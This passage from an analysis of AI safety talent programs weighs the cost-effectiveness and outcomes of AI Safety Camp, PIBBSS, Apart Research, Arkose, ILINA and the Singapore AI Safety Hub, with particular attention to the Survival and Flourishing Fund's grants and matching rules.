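| Participants who become new researchers | Cost each, $60,000 budget | Cost each, $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
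| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% | $37,500 | $187,500 |

The 1.6% comes from treating the camp as pivotal only for the four of 249 participants who said so in the survey. This is probably too low, since some of those who didn't reply must have changed course too, but those four may have given the camp too much credit.

Actual spending gives a narrower range. At $189,000 for 159 people, each new researcher cost about $15,000 if 7.9% is right and about $74,000 if 1.6% is. Holton and Yagudin estimated that a nonprofit funder pays $80,000 to support one safety researcher for a year, slightly more than even the higher figure. If the new researcher stays in the field for several years and someone else pays the salary, that is a good deal for the camp's donors. If the donors also have to pay the salary, they might do better to support someone already trained.

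These figures exclude the participants' own time. If 159 people each work ten hours a week for three months, they do about ten years of full-time work, most of it unpaid. This work produces some useful research, but part of it goes to projects that fail.

The assessment also did not measure how good the new researchers were. It assumed that more safety research is beneficial and that the camp harms nobody. It did not compare participants with rejected applicants, so it could not rule out that some of the eight would have published anyway.

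### What alumni have done

Alumni who answered the survey generally thought the camp had been useful. Fourteen of 20 had listed their camp work on job applications, and 30% said it had greatly helped their careers. Linsefors reported that one participant in the 2023 edition regretted joining because they could have better spent the time learning other things.

By early 2025 the organizers had counted 43 jobs in AI safety among alumni and 10 organizations founded by alumni. Lucius Bushnaq, who went on to work at Apollo Research, said that without the camp he would probably have taken at least a year longer to find a job in the field, and might never have found one. Apollo's two co-founders are also alumni. MATS lists Apollo among its own successes too, so adding up the two programs' achievements would count it twice.

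Projects that started at the camp have received $1.4 million in follow-on grants, according to Ellen. Just over half of that, about $715,000, came from SFF and its Speculators, which is more than twice what SFF has recommended for the camp itself. The total would be stronger evidence of outside support if the money had come from more sources.

One of the organizations that grew out of the camp, AI Standards Lab, helps write technical standards for AI. Ariel Gil, who works there, thinks that European standards would have been "a lot weaker" without it. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $328,000 for the lab and a partner, Holtman Systems Research, more than it recommended for the camp.

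AI Safety Camp (2025) reported that the 2025 edition led to published papers, further grants and some moves into full-time safety work, but gave no totals in its summary. Erik Leklem, a participant in the 2026 edition, wrote on Ellen's fundraising page that the camp was a big part of why he was leaving a US government career for AI safety. Nobody seems to have repeated Arb's count for the recent editions, which are larger and rely more on inexperienced leads than the editions Arb studied.

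### Are the projects good enough?

Oliver Habryka, who had been an SFF Recommender in the round in which the camp received $130,000 in 2021, evaluated the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund. He felt good about the fund's earlier grants to it but thought the camp's newer projects were much worse than the old ones. He was unexcited by nearly all of the leads and topics for an edition he dated to 2023. He considered funding only the few teams he liked, then recommended against a grant.

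Linsefors replied that this was one person's opinion, and that people in AI safety are often unexcited by most of what others in the field do. She expects reviewers to disagree about which projects are good. She accepted any project with a reasonable plan, a believable account of how it could reduce risk and no large potential for harm. For the 2024 edition, the organizers rejected a fifth of the proposals in her area and a third of those in Ellen's.

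Linsefors also argued that participants are adults who can judge the plans for themselves. Chris Leong, who has been both a participant and a lead, donated to the camp but thought this expected too much of people new to the field. This does seem to me to be a weakness of the format, since newcomers join partly because they do not yet know which research is promising.

 

In early 2026 the organizers said they would examine proposals' research assumptions more rigorously, which goes some way toward meeting the objection.

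Another critic, commenting on the 2024 appeal, noted that only two of the papers the camp listed dated from 2022 or later, and argued that MATS now attracts the best applicants. Linsefors agreed that the camp's participants were less talented on average, but said in her replies under the camp's post that this was intentional, because a lower bar lets in capable people whom selective programs miss. Some participants later get into MATS, which supports her argument. She and Ellen also said the camp exists to train people, so papers from its projects are a poor measure of its value.

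### The turn toward stopping AI

Ellen believes that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) cannot be made safe, and he supports projects to stop or slow its development. The same critic doubted Ellen's ability to tell good research from bad, noting that he had promoted essays by Forrest Landry, who argues that such AI is uncontrollable. Ellen acknowledged that some of the essays were too unpolished to share, but said that critics were dismissing the argument without working through it.

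Linsefors answered that she and Ellen chose projects separately, and that most of them were hers. She thinks alignment is probably possible but needs more time, so she favored both kinds of work.

Austin Chen gave $1,000 toward the 2026 edition but hesitated to give more, partly because he found the campaign to stop AI polarizing and thought that getting advanced AI sooner might be good. Ellen replied that slowing down would give alignment researchers more time, and that the 2024 and 2025 editions each had only about five projects on slowing or stopping AI, compared with around five times as many on other topics. But he hoped for more such projects in 2026, and in their latest appeal, the organizers single out slowing AI development as an area where they want to start new projects.

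## PIBBSS, Apart Research and other smaller programs

PIBBSS looks for people who already have a PhD or similar experience in another subject, while AI Safety Camp mostly takes newcomers to research. PIBBSS works on the theory that people who study brains, ecosystems or economies know something useful about intelligent behavior. SFF recommended $1.66 million for PIBBSS between 2023 and 2025. Four smaller programs, Apart Research, Arkose, the ILINA Program and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, received about the same amount combined.

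### The PIBBSS fellowship

PIBBSS has run a three-month summer fellowship since 2022. Applicants don't need a project in mind. Those who pass the written stage develop one over several interviews, while PIBBSS matches them with a mentor who works on AI safety. The charity, now called Principles of Intelligence, says its London fellowship in summer 2026 offered $4,000 a month plus help with housing. It also planned a first winter fellowship for about 20 people in Cape Town from November 2026. The stipend was $3,000 a month, roughly half what MATS pays, plus housing, workday meals and a return flight.

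In May 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totaling $1,686,290 for the summer fellowship, as quoted in Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS*. For 20 fellows, that would be about $84,000 each, much closer to the cost of MATS than of AI Safety Camp, though the grants may have covered more than one summer. The Cooperative AI Foundation supports a separate track on the risks of many AI systems interacting, according to its *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*.

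The 2024 cohort had 12 fellows, one of them a journalist preparing to cover the subject. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders, tools for breaking an AI model's internal activity into separate features. He found that these features appear together in patterns that would not occur if they were independent. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, worked on the mathematics of how neural networks learn.

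### What the fellows did next

In its review of that summer, PIBBSS highlighted six of the 12 fellows. It thought Clarke's move into AI safety had high counterfactual value and that Liokumovich's might not have happened otherwise. Agustín Martínez Suñé received a postdoc offer as a direct result of the fellowship, though an appendix describes the offer as informal. PIBBSS claimed less for Aron Vallinder, saying his project fitted the path he was already on. These are PIBBSS's own judgments, made soon after the program ended.

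Six of eight mentors rated their project's outcome at 7 out of 10 or higher, and most considered the mentoring more useful than their usual work. The second result is more interesting because experienced researchers' time is scarce. But the mentors were rating projects they had helped to shape. One gave modest, believable praise to "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally).

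In 2026, PIBBSS said that more than 73 alumni had gone on to roles in government, AI safety labs, academia and independent research, but it did not say how many people had completed the program. The categories are also broad. Fellows often come from universities, and "academia" would cover both a neuroscientist who returns to neuroscience after a summer on AI and one who sets up an AI safety group. MATS's 75% figure is more specific because it refers to work in AI safety.

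PIBBSS has a better argument than MATS that its fellows would not have entered the field anyway. Many MATS applicants have been preparing for an AI safety career, whereas a mathematician with a faculty job probably has not. But the mathematician also has another career to go back to. PIBBSS could test its effect by reporting how many fellows were still working on AI safety two years later, and how many had planned to do so before they applied.

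### More research in-house

PIBBSS has also become a research organization. In January 2024, it started supporting affiliate researchers for longer periods, and several of them now lead PIRAMID, its research division. Principles of Intelligence's *Introducing PIRAMID* sets out a plan to use methods from statistical physics to understand neural networks. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following every molecule, and PIRAMID is looking for similar summary quantities in AI models.

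One team works on the theory, and another builds tools for examining and steering models. A third creates artificial datasets whose structure is known in advance, so researchers can check whether a tool has found what a model learned or only a plausible explanation. The division hopes to turn these datasets into a public benchmark within a year.

PIRAMID's announcement lists the UK AI Security Institute, the Long-Term Future Fund and Coefficient Giving as supporters. It does not list SFF, but SFF's grants to PIBBSS are for general support and could pay for research as well as fellowships. In early 2026 Principles of Intelligence was hiring research engineers and scientists as well as a new fellowship director. Counting all of SFF's grants to PIBBSS as training money becomes less accurate as the research side grows.

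### What the $1,014,000 was worth

SFF's 2025 recommendation for PIBBSS consisted of $20,000 outright and up to $994,000 in matching funds. PIBBSS could receive part of the match without raising the full $994,000 by the June 2026 deadline, because recipients can claim matching money each quarter, with a minimum payment of $10,000, according to SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*. The recommendation could therefore have been worth anything from $20,000 to $1,014,000. Neither PIBBSS nor SFF appears to have published the amount claimed.

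PIBBSS quite possibly claimed the full pledge. SFF counts large foundations as outside donors, even if they promised the money before SFF announced the pledge, as long as it arrived afterward. A grant the size of Open Philanthropy's could have been enough to claim the whole amount, unless PIBBSS had chosen to exclude that donor. Grants from the Long-Term Future Fund might not qualify, since SFF rules out donations from entities that Tallinn funds.

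The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older AI safety group, claimed its full $1.6 million match from the same round. It received $1.8 million from individual supporters, over two-thirds of it on or after December 25, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*. MIRI is much better known than PIBBSS, so its success is weak evidence of whether PIBBSS could do the same.

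PIBBSS itself probably chose to make nearly all of the money conditional. Applicants tell SFF how much they want as an ordinary grant before matching begins. If SFF's default rules applied, the 2025 figures imply that PIBBSS asked for no more than $20,000 of this kind. The Recommenders may have been willing to give it more without conditions.

To set the boost for accepting a matching pledge, SFF's algorithm first calculates what each applicant would get without matching. It then estimates how much more good the grant would do with the outside donations it is expected to attract, and raises the Recommenders' scores in proportion. For example, if the donations would make a grant do 1.5 times as much good, the algorithm multiplies the scores by 1.5 and divides up the funds again. PIBBSS might well have received less than $1,014,000 if it had asked for an ordinary grant.

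The total amount listed for a program can fall while the guaranteed part rises. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $82,000 for PIBBSS without conditions and $482,000 in matching money. The total fell by 44% from the year before, while the guaranteed part quadrupled.

SFF's lists can also omit funding. PIBBSS has no entry for 2024, yet it thanked SFF for helping to fund that year's fellowship. It appears to have held a Speculation Grant of $240,000, well above the $49,000 the round recommended. PIBBSS still dropped its usual closing retreat because of budget constraints, and later said that a proper ending had been more valuable than it expected.

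### Apart Research and Arkose

Apart Research runs short research contests, usually over a weekend, in which small teams work on an AI safety problem and submit a write-up. It invites promising teams to continue in a longer fellowship. The contests let people try the work with very little commitment, and Apart can see what they produce before offering them a fellowship.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) reports that its Main Track recommended $294,000 for Apart in 2024, including $20,000 that Apart had already received as a Speculation Grant. Apart is not in SFF's 2025 or 2026 lists. The 2024 money would pay for two or three MATS fellows or about 245 places at AI Safety Camp. Whether Apart was a better use of it depends on what entrants do after the contests. Attendance is weak evidence because entering a contest takes little commitment. Papers from the fellowships are better evidence,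 but Apart picks the strongest teams, and some of them might have written a paper anyway. A more informative measure would be how many entrants did further safety work within a year, compared with people who signed up but didn't take part.

Arkose worked to interest established machine learning researchers and engineers in AI safety, largely through one-on-one conversations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $683,000 for Arkose in the first half of 2023. That was the only recommendation Arkose received in SFF's main rounds.

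Arkose's approach could be very efficient, because a professor who moves into AI safety brings skills, students and a salary that a university already pays. But the effect of Arkose's conversations is harder to measure than their number. Someone who agrees to talk about AI safety is probably curious already, and they can say afterward that the talk was helpful without changing their research. Good evidence would be that, a year or more later, they had changed what they worked on more often than similar researchers whom Arkose had not contacted.

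### Comparing measures of success

These programs are difficult to compare because they measure their results differently. Contests can count entrants and outreach programs can count conversations, while fellowships usually report papers and jobs. Apart and Arkose look better on cost per person reached. MATS, which rejects most applicants before the program starts, looks better on the share of alumni with safety jobs. PIBBSS looks better on papers, though its fellows often already know how to write them. Two programs can also count the same success, as MATS and AI Safety Camp both do with Apollo Research.

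Additional years of research are a more common measure. The table shows how many years the grants SFF recommended would have funded at Holton and Yagudin's estimate of $80,000 per researcher per year.

| Program and round | SFF recommendation | Researcher-years at $80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Apart Research, 2024 | $294,000 | 3.7 |
| Arkose, 2023-H1 | $683,000 | 8.5 |
| ILINA Program, 2025 | $369,000 | 4.6 |
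| Singapore AI Safety Hub, 2025 | $336,000 | 4.2 |
| PIBBSS, 2025, if fully matched | $1,014,000 | 12.7 |

The grant to Arkose could be justified if it led nine established researchers to move into safety a year earlier than they otherwise would have, provided their universities or employers kept paying them. Conversations that changed nobody's work would not justify it, even if there were ten times as many. The comparison is rough, since SFF was not necessarily the only funder and a year of a professor's work may be worth more than a year of a beginner's. It also leaves out the salaries of new researchers whom donors would have to support. Still, added years of safety work are the right kind of result to measure, and a program could estimate them by following up with the people it had reached.

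### Do regional programs reach different people?

The ILINA Program, based in Nairobi, trains African researchers and does its own research on AI governance. The Singapore AI Safety Hub gives people in and around Singapore a place to meet, learn and work. SFF was still supporting both in 2026.

Their 2025 grants had broader backing than the one for PIBBSS, which came almost entirely from the Freedom Track. The Survival and Flourishing Fund attributes $203,000 of ILINA's $369,000 to the Main Track, $79,000 to the Fairness Track, and the rest to the average of all the Recommenders' scores. Speculators had given ILINA $210,000 before the round ended. The hub's money came from the same three sources, mostly the Main Track, and all but $36,000 was unconditional.

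The 2026 recommendations were larger, but many more of the dollars had conditions attached.

| Program | 2025 unconditional | 2025 matching | 2026 unconditional | 2026 matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILINA Program | $369,000 | – | $121,000 | $459,000 |
| Singapore AI Safety Hub | $300,000 | $36,000 | $474,000 | $496,000 |

ILINA's total rose by 57%, but its guaranteed funding fell by two-thirds. The hub did better on both measures. It now receives its money through its own company rather than through Impact Academy, as it did previously. That company is also the receiving organization for up to $667,000 for another grantee, Neo Research.

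The argument for regional programs is that talented people may be unable to spend months in Berkeley or London because of visas, family or a job. Someone who trains near home may also be more likely to stay and advise a local government or start a research group. Martínez Suñé, the PIBBSS fellow, began setting up an AI safety scholarship program for Argentina after his summer in London. His case is mixed evidence for regional programs, since he was able to attend a program in London and it helped him begin that work.

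PIBBSS accepts applicants to its Cape Town fellowship from every country and pays for their flights, so the cohort may include few Africans, and the location is limited evidence of regional reach. AI Safety Camp already lets people take part online from anywhere, so ILINA and the Singapore hub have to offer something an online team cannot, such as regular contact with colleagues or connections to local institutions.

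SFF's Recommenders supported both programs, which suggests that they found the case for them persuasive, but not that other programs would have missed the participants. ILINA and the hub could find out by asking each new participant whether they had applied to MATS, PIBBSS or the camp, whether they had got in, and whether they could have gone. If most had never applied or could not travel, the regional programs would be adding people to the field. If many had turned down places elsewhere, the benefit would have to come from better or cheaper training, or from keeping those people in Nairobi or Singapore.
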